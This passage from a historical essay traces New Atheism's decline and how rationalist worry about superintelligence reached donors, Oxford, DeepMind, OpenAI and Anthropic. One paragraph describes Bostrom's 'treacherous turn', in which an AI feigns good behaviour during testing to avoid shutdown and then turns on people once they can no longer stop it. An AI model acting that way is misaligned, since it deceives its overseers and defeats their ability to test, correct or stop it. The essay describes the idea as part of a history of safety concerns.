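Harris turned to AI about ten years after that book. In a 2016 TED talk he said the danger followed from three assumptions: that intelligence comes from processing information in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible. He added that circuits run about a million times faster than brain cells, so a machine no cleverer than a team of good researchers could do 20,000 years of their work in a week. Atheists can accept the first assumption more easily than people who think minds need souls, so atheism did make this argument easier to accept. But the assumptions establish only that machines will become more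 intelligent than people. The danger depends on what the machines then do, and Yudkowsky's premises about goals address that question. Harris interviewed him at length on his podcast in 2018.

Dennett also warned about AI before his death in 2024, but he mainly feared that programs posing as people would destroy trust. Neither he nor Harris left New Atheism for the rationalists. Harris brought the subject to his own large audience.

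Émile Torres tried to combine the two movements. In January 2016 Torres wrote *Curiosity, Superintelligence, and the Benzene Molecule* for the blog *Debunking Christianity*, to introduce a forthcoming book called *The End*. The book argued that religious extremists would become far more dangerous because new technologies would let a small group do enormous damage. Torres therefore wanted atheists to study existential risk, and people who studied existential risk to read the critics of religion.

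By then Torres was frustrated with New Atheism. It was supposed to be about following evidence, but some of its leaders came across as dogmatic. Torres suggested that the best way to make people atheists might be to teach them to care about why they should accept a claim, instead of telling them religion is wrong. Yudkowsky had proposed much the same thing seven years earlier.

Two years later, Torres's *A Detailed Critique of One Section* defended the study of existential risk against Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker had complained that a "drumbeat of doom" might make people give up, citing a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked grim and that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and their families. Torres replied that writers on existential risk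 also stressed how valuable the future could be, and shared Pinker's conditional optimism. The survey is weak evidence that warnings make people withdraw, because withdrawn people may have been gloomier to begin with. Torres later became one of the harshest critics of the rationalists and effective altruists.

### Pinker against Alexander

Pinker had argued against AI doom for years before he and Scott Alexander quarrelled about it in public. In an essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, he placed it in a long line of scares that included the population bomb, the Y2K computer bug and grey goo. He thought people who feared superintelligence were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto it. Evolution gave ambitious men a drive to dominate others, he argued, but nobody has to build a machine with the same drive.

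Pinker's argument starts from the first premise of Yudkowsky's, that intelligence and goals are separate. Pinker infers that a clever machine need not want power, while Yudkowsky infers that it need not want anything good. They disagree about Yudkowsky's second premise, that power would be useful to a machine with almost any goal, and Pinker's comparison with ambitious men does not refute that premise.

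On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote "We're both rationalists", praised Alexander's integrity and said they agreed on almost everything. But he called most of the doom scenarios preposterous, starting with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. He dismissed formal debates as a spectator sport that rewards clever put-downs. Torres had said something similar in 2016. New Atheists, especially Hitchens, had made their names in such debates, but Alexander had never taken part in one.

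Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, responds to four of Pinker's arguments. The first is that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can be extended from animals to people to superintelligence. Pinker wrote that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the improvement continues, some later model will surpass people. He points out that scores on different mental tests rise and fall together in humans, in rats and across generations of AI. He also reminds Pinker of a debate in 2022, when models could not reliably add one trophy to two. Pinker had doubted that bigger models would fix such mistakes, but they soon did.

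Alexander clearly has the stronger case on the forecasts, since AI has passed several of the limits Pinker expected. His reply deals less fully with the need for experiments. If a superintelligence has to build laboratories and wait for results, it may be much cleverer than people and still pull ahead of them only slowly. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in 2008.

Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It opens with a scene from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI releases biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, higher than the betting odds on Marco Rubio becoming the next Republican presidential candidate.

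The essay also attacks such numbers in general. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical reply to both men, reports that Pinker calls them "moods with decimal points". This is a fair complaint about the starting estimates. Rationalists would answer that anyone who calls a scenario preposterous is also estimating its probability, just without giving a number.

Robbins reports two more disagreements between Pinker and Alexander. Pinker calls concern for the suffering of machines "depraved", while Alexander compares people who dismiss it to the surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthetic. Pinker also thinks people have some protection because AI needs chips and electricity that humans supply, but Alexander expects people to give up control of that supply voluntarily. Forste had offered the extropians a similar reassurance in 1996. Both reassurances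 are weak because machines might learn to run the power stations and chip factories themselves.

Robbins also noticed how much the two men share. Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. Four days after the essay appeared, Shermer (2026) hosted Pinker for about an hour on the podcast of *Skeptic*, in an episode titled *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*. The magazine has spent decades debunking psychics and creationists, and its subjects now included the rationalists.

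### Were the rationalists New Atheists?

The two movements certainly shared readers. Most of LessWrong's readers were atheists, and some had come from the blog *Common Sense Atheism*. A 2012 blog post, *Trying to See Through*, addressed as one group the people who "identify as rationalists, skeptics, or atheists" and read LessWrong. But that is one blogger's impression. The surveys of LessWrong's readers asked about belief in God, not involvement in New Atheism, and plenty of atheists never cared for Dawkins.

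The overlap would also make up a much larger share of LessWrong's readers than of New Atheism's followers. Suppose LessWrong had 10,000 regular readers, of whom 8,000 had followed New Atheism, and New Atheism had a million followers. Then 80 percent of LessWrong's readers would have been New Atheists, but only 0.8 percent of New Atheists would have read LessWrong. These numbers are invented, though the real difference in size was probably at least as large. New Atheism could have lost nearly all its followers without LessWrong gaining or losing many.

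The rationalists' founders did not come from New Atheism. Yudkowsky was already writing about superintelligence eight years before Harris's first book. In a 2009 essay he split atheism into "untheism", living without religion, and "antitheism", opposing it. New Atheism was antitheist by definition, while LessWrong was mostly untheist. Its members used religion as an example far more often than they campaigned against it.

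Some skeptics didn't think the rationalists were on their side. The science journalist John Horgan introduced an interview with Yudkowsky, Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, by saying that he was always astonished by smart people who believed preposterous things. His examples were Yudkowsky and Francis Collins, a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

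## Why did New Atheism decline?

In the mid-2010s people rapidly lost interest in New Atheism, but Americans kept leaving organised religion at about the same slow pace as before, so a return to faith can't explain the decline. Former members, critics and a few academics have offered many other explanations, most of them in blog posts and most with very little data.

### What the figures show

Some of the best data are the search, traffic and newspaper figures in Alexander's 2019 essay on Slate Star Codex. On average, Google searches for terms related to atheism peaked in 2012, then fell slightly at first and steeply around 2015.

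That average combines two trends. Searches for "creationism" and "Biblical contradictions" fell throughout the period, and so did visits to Talk Origins and Internet Infidels, two old websites for people who liked to debate believers. Talk Origins had a numbered index of almost a thousand creationist arguments, with a rebuttal for each. Searches for "atheist", "agnostic" and "freethinker", visits to two activist blog sites, and the word counts from *The New York Times* rose for most of the period, peaked around 2012, stayed high for a few years and dropped around 2016. Alexander concluded that the debaters had given way to activists, who spent less time arguing with creationists and more time complaining about them to each other.

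Google reports searches for a topic as a share of all searches, so the share can fall because more people are searching for other things. But the website and newspaper figures follow much the same pattern. In *Whatever happened to new atheism?*, the main academic study of the decline, Kettell (2025) also used Google's figures and found a longer peak, from the end of 2009 to the start of 2014.

Attendance at atheist rallies also fell. The Reason Rally in Washington drew 10,000 to 20,000 people in March 2012, according to The Stream's *The Death of ‘New Atheism’*. So few people came to a second rally in 2016 that many atheists considered it a failure. The famous authors had faded from the news somewhat earlier. The Millions' *What Ever Happened to the New Atheism?* appeared in 2011, a year before the peak Alexander identified, while the movement those authors had inspired was still growing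 online and on campuses.

Meanwhile, the share of American adults with no religious affiliation rose from 16 percent in 2007 to just under 20 percent in 2012 and 32 percent in 2022, on the polling figures Kettell cites. Most of these people are not atheists. A commenter on Alexander's essay gave a breakdown that works out as follows for every 1,000 Americans:

- 31 called themselves atheists.
- 40 called themselves agnostics.
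- 158 said they were "nothing in particular", and only about 32 of these said they did not believe in God.

Even if every agnostic is counted as an unbeliever, unbelievers make up 103 of the 229 people without a religion. RealClearReligion's *Why New Atheism Crumbled* (2026) reports that the openly nonreligious grew from 2 percent of the country in 2011 to 4 percent by 2021, with no growth since. So the group New Atheism most wanted to enlarge doubled in the decade when the movement collapsed.

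### A theory of where evil comes from

Alexander thinks New Atheism was a "failed hamartiology". Hamartiology is the branch of theology that studies sin and its origin. He argues that in the early 2000s the internet brought progressives into daily contact with people who would not give up views that progressives found horrible. Progressives wanted to know what was wrong with these people, and New Atheists blamed religion. This explanation covered George W. Bush's voters, creationists and opponents of gay rights, and it did not require progressives to question any of their own beliefs.

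Blaming religion was awkward for the Democratic Party, which relied on large numbers of Catholic Latinos and black Baptists. After 2008 Bush was gone. In August 2014 a policeman in Ferguson, Missouri, shot Michael Brown, an unarmed black teenager, and the protests made racism the main subject of progressive politics. Progressives could now explain the same opponents by racism and sexism, without insulting the party's own supporters. Alexander thinks most atheist activists had cared more about explaining evil than about God, so they switched easily.

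His best examples are the blogs. On the day he wrote, the front page of *Pharyngula*, once the biggest atheist blog, was mostly about racism and masculinity. Many other atheist bloggers had moved to *The Orbit*, a site that described them as "committed to social justice". He also charted searches for words connected with racism, which rose as searches about atheism fell.

But this doesn't show that the same people moved from one cause to the other, and a few famous bloggers may not resemble their readers. Alexander admits that he had stopped reading atheist blogs during the crucial years. The dates also fit only partly, since the searches began to decline about two years before Ferguson, though they fell most steeply soon after it.

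When people object that the atheists most visible online today dislike social justice activism, Alexander replies that these are the ones who stayed. *In (reluctant) defense of the atheist movement* (2019), by a blogger who took part from 2007 to 2017, calls this "evaporative cooling". If 45 of the 60 progressives in a group of 100 leave, the progressive share falls from 60 percent to 27 percent although nobody has changed their mind. The blogger remembers student atheist groups that were extremely friendly to gay people, including some where most members were gay, lesbian or bisexual. In polls, atheists in 2019 were still more progressive than other Americans on transgender issues, but the movement was not very welcoming to transgender people, as one would expect if its more progressive members had left.

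### Faults it had from the start

Jacobin agrees that New Atheism was a theory of what is wrong with the world, and argues that it failed because religion can't explain all the world's problems. Hitchens stated a strong version of that theory in 2008, when he said he was "absolutely convinced that the main source of hatred in the world is religion".

If religion were the main thing dividing Americans, politics should have become calmer as they became less religious. Instead, the average gap between Republicans and Democrats on ten political values nearly doubled in the decade to 2014, from 17 to 31 percentage points. This is only a rough test, since other causes could have outweighed a calming effect. It doesn't refute Hitchens, but it gave his followers a reason to look for another explanation. Jacobin's argument is probably right about the theory but less convincing about why the movement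 declined, since many movements have survived for generations with a mistaken idea about the source of all evil.

Others blame the leaders' manners. Alexander's *How Did New Atheism Fail So Miserably?* (2017) describes them as "alienating a society that agreed with them about everything". Philosophers had also complained for years that the New Atheist books were shallow. *Atheist movement postmortems* (2019) answers that the authors' job was to rally people, and that a movement can find its experts later.

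New Atheism was growing fast in 2007, when Dawkins and Hitchens were just as rude and their philosophy was no better. Critics who attribute the decline to these faults need to explain why the public stopped tolerating them several years later.

### A word that meant different things

Kettell, who teaches politics at the University of Warwick, tried to explain the timing. He studied what American atheists had said about their own movement over two decades in blog posts, talks, interviews, podcasts and videos. He then compared their story with a standard model in which a social movement has a life cycle of four stages:

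1. **Emergence:** many people share a grievance but have no organisation.
2. **Coalescence:** they find leaders, goals and a common identity.
3. **Bureaucratisation:** they build formal organisations with settled strategies.
4. **Decline:** the movement wins, stops functioning or becomes part of the establishment.

New Atheism went through the first two stages quickly. American atheists reported discrimination at work and in housing, and most Americans told pollsters they would not vote for an atheist president. The bestsellers gave atheists a rallying point, and the internet let them find each other easily. Between August 2009 and May 2012, the Secular Student Alliance grew from 129 campus groups to 328.

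The movement never reached the third stage, bureaucratisation. It had grown up online without a central body, in a country that already had several older atheist organisations. Kettell found that it fragmented and then collapsed, rather than declining in an orderly way.

He traces this to the word "atheism", which he calls an empty signifier, a term that can unite people because each of them gives it a different meaning. To a libertarian, atheism might mean that no priest can tell him what to do, while a feminist might see it as a rejection of religious rules about women's bodies. Both can attend the same rally, but if its organisers have to decide whether to campaign for abortion rights or adopt a policy on sexual harassment, the word doesn't help them decide, and each side may feel that the other is hijacking the cause.

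In 2011, the blogger Rebecca Watson said in a video that a man had propositioned her in a lift at four in the morning during an atheist convention in Dublin, and that it had made her uncomfortable. She received a lot of abuse. Dawkins wrote a parody letter addressed to "Dear Muslima", comparing her complaint with the much worse treatment of women in Islamic societies. Atheists called the affair Elevatorgate. According to The Nation's *Atheists Show Their Sexist Side*, women who said that powerful older men had harassed them at conferences were mocked and accused of lying.

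In August 2012 another blogger, Jen McCreight, called for a new wave of atheism that would also fight racism, sexism and homophobia, and it became known as Atheism Plus. The *New Statesman*, *Salon* and *The Guardian* praised it within a week. PZ Myers, the biologist who wrote *Pharyngula*, suggested that atheists who rejected its values call themselves "Asshole Atheists". The historian Richard Carrier told them, "You are hereby disowned". Opponents answered that atheism is only the absence of belief in gods and has no politics. A popular YouTuber accused feminists of poisoning the movement.

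Bruce Gerencser recognised the tone of Atheism Plus supporters from fundamentalist Christianity, which he had left a few years earlier. In *Atheism Has Fundamentalists Too*, Gerencser (2026) recalls that they treated everyone as either with them or against them, and that he ended up among those against. He writes that they wanted a longer confession of faith than the Christians had.

The Atheism Plus label soon disappeared, but the two sides did not reconcile. In 2015 American Atheists, one of the older organisations, sent a speaker to the main annual conference of American conservatives to appeal for atheist votes. Within a few years, some atheists on the right were proposing an alliance with Christians against "woke" politics. Religion Watch's *Whatever happened to the atheist movement?* (2025), a summary of Kettell's study, notes that each side now found its closest allies outside atheism.

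Not everyone accepts that the quarrels destroyed the movement. In *The death of movements*, a post on an atheist blog network, Siggy (2026) calls the story of the "feminist wars" "local mythology". The biologist Jerry Coyne, who writes the blog *Why Evolution Is True*, complained in *Is there an atheist "movement", and is it afflicted with toxic misogyny?* (2017) that people use anecdotes instead of statistics to argue that atheists are especially sexist, when anybody can find a few atheists who are jerks. He admitted that his own view, that they are not, was just an impression based on the atheists he knew.

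The objection applies to Kettell as well. His sources probably exaggerate the importance of the fights, because people who were angry about Atheism Plus wrote a lot about it, while those who lost interest mostly wrote nothing. He also studied only one movement. Feminism and socialism have survived more than a century of bitter splits, so a split alone doesn't end a movement. His argument works only if atheists had less in common to begin with, which is plausible. The timing is also ambiguous. Atheism Plus appeared in the year when interest peaked, but interest stayed high for some time afterwards, perhaps partly because people enjoyed watching the fight.

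### Bush, Obama and Islam

New Atheism also lost a useful enemy when the Bush administration ended. An essay in the American magazine The Point argues that New Atheism had suited liberals under Bush because they were badly divided over the Iraq war. Hitchens supported the invasion, while Dawkins, Harris and Dennett did not. But liberals on both sides could agree that the people running the war were irrational, and New Atheism let them say so without settling whether the war was just. When Barack Obama won in 2008, Dawkins was delighted with his learning, and the comedian Bill Maher guessed that he was an atheist pretending to be a Christian. With a technocrat in the White House, liberals had less need for people who attacked the religious right.

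*New Atheism is dead, long live New Atheism*, on Razib Khan's website, adds that the next Republican leader, Donald Trump, was "a cultural Christian at best". Trump's opponents seldom criticized him for being too religious.

Obama's election can't be the whole explanation, because the movement kept growing for about four years after it. The number of campus groups more than doubled during his first term.

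When Alexander asked his readers why New Atheism had declined, the most popular answer was that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, criticism of religion had turned into criticism of Islam, which began to look racist. He objected that the attacks came five years before *The God Delusion* and about a decade before New Atheism's peak.

This is a good objection if the attacks were supposed to have caused the decline directly, but *What Became of Atheism, Part One*, by the critic Freddie deBoer, gives a less direct explanation that it doesn't rule out. DeBoer thinks the important change was that American liberals started to defend Muslims, partly to oppose Republicans. The New Atheists kept getting into controversies about Islam, so liberals gradually came to see the whole movement as conservative, although many had earlier assumed it was on the left. After that, being a New Atheist hurt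 people's social standing at universities and in journalism, and people removed the word "atheist" from their dating profiles.

The best-known controversies fit these dates. Harris argued that airport security should single out people who looked as if they might be Muslim, and the security expert he invited to discuss the idea rejected it. In October 2014, shortly before the steepest fall in searches, he and Maher argued heatedly about Islam with the actor Ben Affleck on Maher's television show. But deBoer offers no figures, and the fall had begun by 2013, so it must have had another cause too.

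The left has rejected New Atheism as reactionary, while parts of the right have rejected atheism because they think it helped the left and made progressives worse. Mano Singham, a retired physicist, writes in *Using the mantle of science to advance reactionary views* (2026) that he once proudly called himself a New Atheist but now finds the label embarrassing. Paul (2026) complains in *New Faitheism*, a defence of New Atheism, that the public now associates it with "wokeness" and loneliness.

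### Did New Atheism win?

Jerry Coyne thinks all these explanations wrongly assume that the movement failed. A Catholic group had published five reasons why New Atheism failed, among them Obama's election, Elevatorgate and Dawkins's posts on Twitter. Coyne (2026), in *Once again, the superstitionists proclaim the death of New Atheism*, replied that it "did its job and then moved on". He wrote that calling it a failure is like saying the campaign for women's votes failed because there are no suffragists any more. He pointed to polls showing a rise in people without a religion since Harris's first book in 2004, though he conceded that the rise may have temporarily levelled off. He called Elevatorgate "a tempest in a teapot" because it had not made anyone believe in God again. It surely hadn't, but most people who blame Elevatorgate are trying to explain why activists left the movement, which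 they could do while remaining atheists.

Coyne's own case partly supports him. He spent three years on a book about science and religion and then grew tired of repeating himself, although he was as much an atheist as ever. deBoer suspects that many people got bored in the same way, because there are hardly ever new facts about God to argue over. UnHerd compares the New Atheists with the campaigners against Britain's Corn Laws, who are no longer heard from. Those laws were tariffs that kept bread expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846.

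The movement also had a more modest aim than ending religion. In 2007 Dawkins's foundation began a campaign to persuade atheists to "come out", modelled on the gay rights movement. Many had thought they were nearly alone. A commenter on Alexander's essay cited a study that estimated the number of atheists without relying on people to call themselves atheists. It found a roughly 80 percent chance that more than a fifth of Americans did not believe in God, at a time when about 3 percent used the label. Once people had found each other online and discovered that nothing terrible happened when they told their families, they needed the movement less. The share of Americans willing to vote for an atheist president rose from 54 percent in 2012 to 60 percent at the end of the decade. Alexander had resisted this explanation because unbelief had grown so little, but he accepted that atheism could become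 more respectable without becoming much more common.

Osorio, in *Contra Coyne on New Atheism’s success*, replied as a fellow atheist that Coyne had chosen a comparison that works against him. The suffragists did not stop when people changed their minds, because they wanted the vote, and they continued until the law gave it to them. Osorio thinks atheists should similarly have gone on until governments stopped favouring religion. As far as he could tell, none of the well-known New Atheist books is specifically about separating church and state. He thinks the movement "imploded" with most of the work undone. (His list of the work includes making it a felony to give children religious instruction, which goes a long way beyond equal treatment.)

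Osorio also claims that nobody is doing this work now, which is wrong. The Freedom From Religion Foundation, which dates from 1978, has more than 40,000 members and sues American officials who promote religion. A reporter for the Catholic magazine The Lamp attended its convention in October 2025. *The Faithless Faithful*, published in the magazine, describes the foundation's latest case, on behalf of a man whom South Carolina had barred from being a poll watcher because he would not swear "so help me God". One of the foundation's presidents joked that the members' average age was 66.6. Its leaders find the New Atheists too brash and don't try to convert anyone. The foundation had its own split in 2024, when it withdrew an article by Coyne on the definition of a woman, and he, Dawkins and Pinker resigned from the honorary board. It survived, so an atheist organisation with a legal programme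 and paying members can continue after a fight over gender and after atheism goes out of fashion.

The New Atheists may also deserve less credit for the change in belief than Coyne gives them. Americans were already leaving religion before 2004, and Alexander's figures show a slow, steady trend with no obvious jump when the bestsellers appeared. There is a stronger case that the movement made atheism respectable, since activists worked on that directly. But the campus groups grew fastest while acceptance was improving, which suggests that some acceptance helps a movement before more of it makes the movement unnecessary.

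Recent events have made victory look less secure. Paul cites polls in which the share of Americans who thought religion was gaining influence rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 31 percent in 2025. Several famous atheists besides Hirsi Ali have become Christians or moved closer to Christianity. Dawkins called himself a "cultural Christian" in 2024, though he later said he still considered the religion "nonsensical wishful thinking".

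### Aim, membership and politics

Several of these explanations depend on New Atheism's aim. Coming out as an atheist became less urgent as atheism became more respectable, the argument about God produced nothing new, and progressives found a theory of evil that suited them better. Kettell's explanation and the fights over sexism concern the movement's members, who agreed about God and often about little else. Bush's departure and liberals' changed views on Islam were part of the wider politics of the time.

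The problems of membership and politics could also have affected the rationalists, who were arguing online in the same years. In 2019 the Reddit forum for readers of *Slate Star Codex* split, with arguments about race, gender and similar subjects moving to a separate forum. But the explanations based on New Atheism's aim are much harder to apply to the rationalists, because in 2016 nobody could claim that superintelligence was safe, and there was new evidence about AI to argue over every year.

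## How did the worry spread from a web forum to donors, laboratories and governments?

In 2005 the people who feared superintelligence had a small charity, a few mailing lists and one philosopher with a post at Oxford. In September 2026 one researcher's resignation letter led members of the US Congress to demand a special session on AI. Grant databases, job announcements and emails released in lawsuits document much of how the worry spread between those dates. Other claims about the rationalists' influence are much harder to check because they rest only on a resemblance between their ideas and somebody else's.

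### An institute and a book

Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute in November 2005, in a new Oxford school that the computer entrepreneur James Martin had paid for. Sandberg joined the staff. Both had argued about AI on the extropians' list in 1996, and they were now paid to work on it. Between 2008 and 2010 the institute's researchers published 22 journal articles and 34 chapters in academic books. They also advised governments, including those of Britain, the United States and Singapore.

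Their greatest success was Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky had already argued much of the same case, and Bostrom cites him, but the book has the careful tone of an academic philosopher and came from Oxford University Press. One of its best-known ideas is the "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI with bad goals behaves well during testing so that people don't switch it off, then turns on them once they can no longer stop it. Years of good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence that an AI was safe. Bostrom divided the remedies into limiting what an AI can do, for instance by cutting it off from the internet, and shaping its goals. He expected the limits to work only for a while.

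The book reached people with the money to act on it. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended the book too. In a second post, the people he thanked for reading his drafts included Muehlhauser, who was running Yudkowsky's institute, and Dario Amodei, a researcher who later co-founded Anthropic.

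The Oxford institute's faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020, and the university closed it on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed "administrative headwinds". Its reputation had also suffered in January 2023, when Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the extropians' list in 1996. Its former staff kept working on the subject. Bostrom spoke in *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*, a discussion programme the University of Oxford held in 2026, and Sandberg leads the programme's research.

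### The donors

The table lists some of the largest publicly known sums. Gifts differ from investments because investors hope to get their money back.

| Year | From | To | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2006 | Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | Over $1.6 million in gifts |
| 2010–11 | Peter Thiel | DeepMind | About £1.4 million invested |
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million gift |
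| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million gift over three years |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Humanity Institute | Up to £13.4 million in gifts |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | A new centre for technology policy at Georgetown University | $55 million gift |
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others | Anthropic | $124 million invested |
| 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried's companies | Anthropic | About $500 million invested |
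| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Many projects | About $160 million promised |

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the first rich donor, but he later changed his mind about the people he had funded. According to recordings obtained by *The Washington Post*, he said in private lectures in 2025 that the Antichrist might be someone like Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky wanted to stop science.

Tallinn, who helped write Skype, is the clearest case of a donor whom the essays themselves persuaded. He read them in 2009, arranged to meet Yudkowsky and began donating to his institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Tallinn also helped found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts in 2014. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute his $10 million in January 2015, days after it had brought AI researchers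 together in Puerto Rico to discuss safety. That summer the institute divided about $7 million among 37 research teams. A centre run by Bostrom got $1.5 million and MIRI got $250,000. Most of the rest went to university researchers with no connection to LessWrong, so the gift gave ordinary computer scientists a reason to work on the problem.

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna came to the cause through effective altruism. Their foundation worked with Holden Karnofsky, a former hedge fund analyst who had co-founded a charity evaluator, and the partnership became Open Philanthropy. In May 2012 Karnofsky had posted a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. He thought donations to it would probably do little good. He also argued that an AI could work like Google Maps, which shows a driver the best route but doesn't drive the car, and that such a tool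 would be much safer than the agents Yudkowsky feared. Readers voted his post one of the most popular in the site's history.

In 2016 Karnofsky explained publicly that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy made it a priority. His view of MIRI had changed less. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 that year but noted strong reservations about its research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised $30 million to OpenAI.

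### How effective altruists adopted the cause

Effective altruism first focused on poverty. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded a society whose members promised to give at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Ord then worked at Bostrom's institute, which shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Effective altruists compare causes by asking how big the problem is, how few people are already working on it, and how much difference one more person or dollar would make. For anyone who accepted Bostrom's sums about future people, AI came out far ahead on the first question. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, and the chance of one from badly aligned AI at one in ten, higher than for any other single danger. AI also did well on the second question.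 The movement's careers charity, 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2022 that only about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe. AI was always weakest on the third question because nobody could measure whether the work was helping, which was also the problem with the arithmetic about small reductions in risk.

Bankman-Fried promised by far the most money. When he was a student, MacAskill had persuaded him over lunch to earn a lot and give it away. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and in February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away up to $1 billion that year for the long-term future. In November customers discovered that FTX didn't have their money. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of its grants. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and he is serving 25 years.

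FTX's bankruptcy lawyers then tried to recover gifts, including almost $5 million from the organisations behind CFAR and LessWrong. They raised more by selling FTX's shares in Anthropic, a safety-minded AI company, for about $1.3 billion in 2024. The proceeds helped repay the people Bankman-Fried had cheated.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

From 2006 to 2012 the Singularity Institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with Thiel's backing. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who were starting DeepMind in London, spoke at the August 2010 summit. The institute's Canadian branch had already given Legg a $10,000 prize for his research on superintelligence. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel at a party in Thiel's house after the conference. Thiel's venture fund became DeepMind's first major investor, and Tallinn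 and Musk also bought shares. Google bought the company in 2014.

OpenAI began partly as a response to Google's purchase of DeepMind. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought people almost certainly could not stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public when Musk later sued OpenAI. Altman, Musk and their colleagues announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges, most of which were never paid.

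When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI its $30 million in 2017, Karnofsky joined the board. The foundation disclosed in its announcement that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Christiano had written about alignment on LessWrong for years.

In 2021 the Amodeis and several colleagues left to found Anthropic because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Its first big round of investment came mostly from people who already worried about AI. Evan Hubinger, one of its senior alignment researchers, had come from MIRI. In 2023 the company named five trustees of the body that would eventually choose most of its directors, including Christiano and the head of an effective altruist charity. But Anthropic is not simply an effective altruist organisation, and Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she does not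 identify with the term "effective altruist".

In the critical primer *Rationalists*, Kleske (2026) claims much more broadly that all three companies "trace their intellectual DNA" to the rationalist subculture. The money and introductions support some of this claim for DeepMind, and the posts and friendships support more of it for Anthropic. But Hassabis had wanted to build thinking machines since he was a boy, and most of the engineers at all three companies trained in ordinary computer science departments.

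### Did the warnings speed up AI?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can.) He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly any investor took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, and it suited him to say that a stern critic was responsible for his company. Yudkowsky had written in 2021 that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival".

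The case is strongest for OpenAI, because in the emails Altman reasons from the danger to the need for another laboratory. Anthropic's founders reasoned much the same way about OpenAI. Both companies wanted to be the careful one, but they added to the competition. Hanson had warned in 2008 that talk of a contest with one winner would encourage this.

People who worried about safety also did some of the work that made the systems more powerful. In January 2020 ten OpenAI researchers, four of whom later helped found Anthropic, published a paper on "scaling laws". They found that a language model's errors in predicting text fell smoothly as its makers used more computing power. The measure of error was proportional to the computing power raised to the power −0.05, so ten times as much computing reduced it to

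10<sup>−0.05</sup> ≈ 0.89

of its former value, a fall of about 11 percent. That sounds small, but it was reliable over a huge range, and it told companies that they could buy better models by spending more.

Safety research itself had a similar effect. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Dario Amodei and others showed that a system could learn from human judgements. People compare two of its attempts and pick the better one, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the system learns to produce attempts that the second program rates highly. The researchers hoped this would help align AI with what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a program that continued a text into ChatGPT, which answered questions helpfully. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 drew large technology companies into the race.

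However, much of the essential work had nothing to do with the rationalists. Geoffrey Hinton and two students in Toronto set off the modern boom in 2012 with a program that recognised images. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. With faster chips, somebody would have been tempted to build big models even if nobody had read Bostrom. The warnings still probably sped up the arrival of powerful AI, but nobody can say whether by months or by several years.

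It is also unclear how much harm an earlier arrival would do. Suppose that 20 people would have worked on alignment for 30 years without the warnings, and that 1,000 people work on it for 15 years with them. The warnings would then raise the total from 600 person-years of research to 15,000, but halve the time available. That would make the world safer if alignment mostly requires more researchers, and more dangerous if it requires governments to act or people to learn slowly from their mistakes. Tallinn, who had put money into both DeepMind and Anthropic hoping to make them safer, told the news site Semafor in 2023 that he thought he had failed.

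### A sentence, a board and a bestseller

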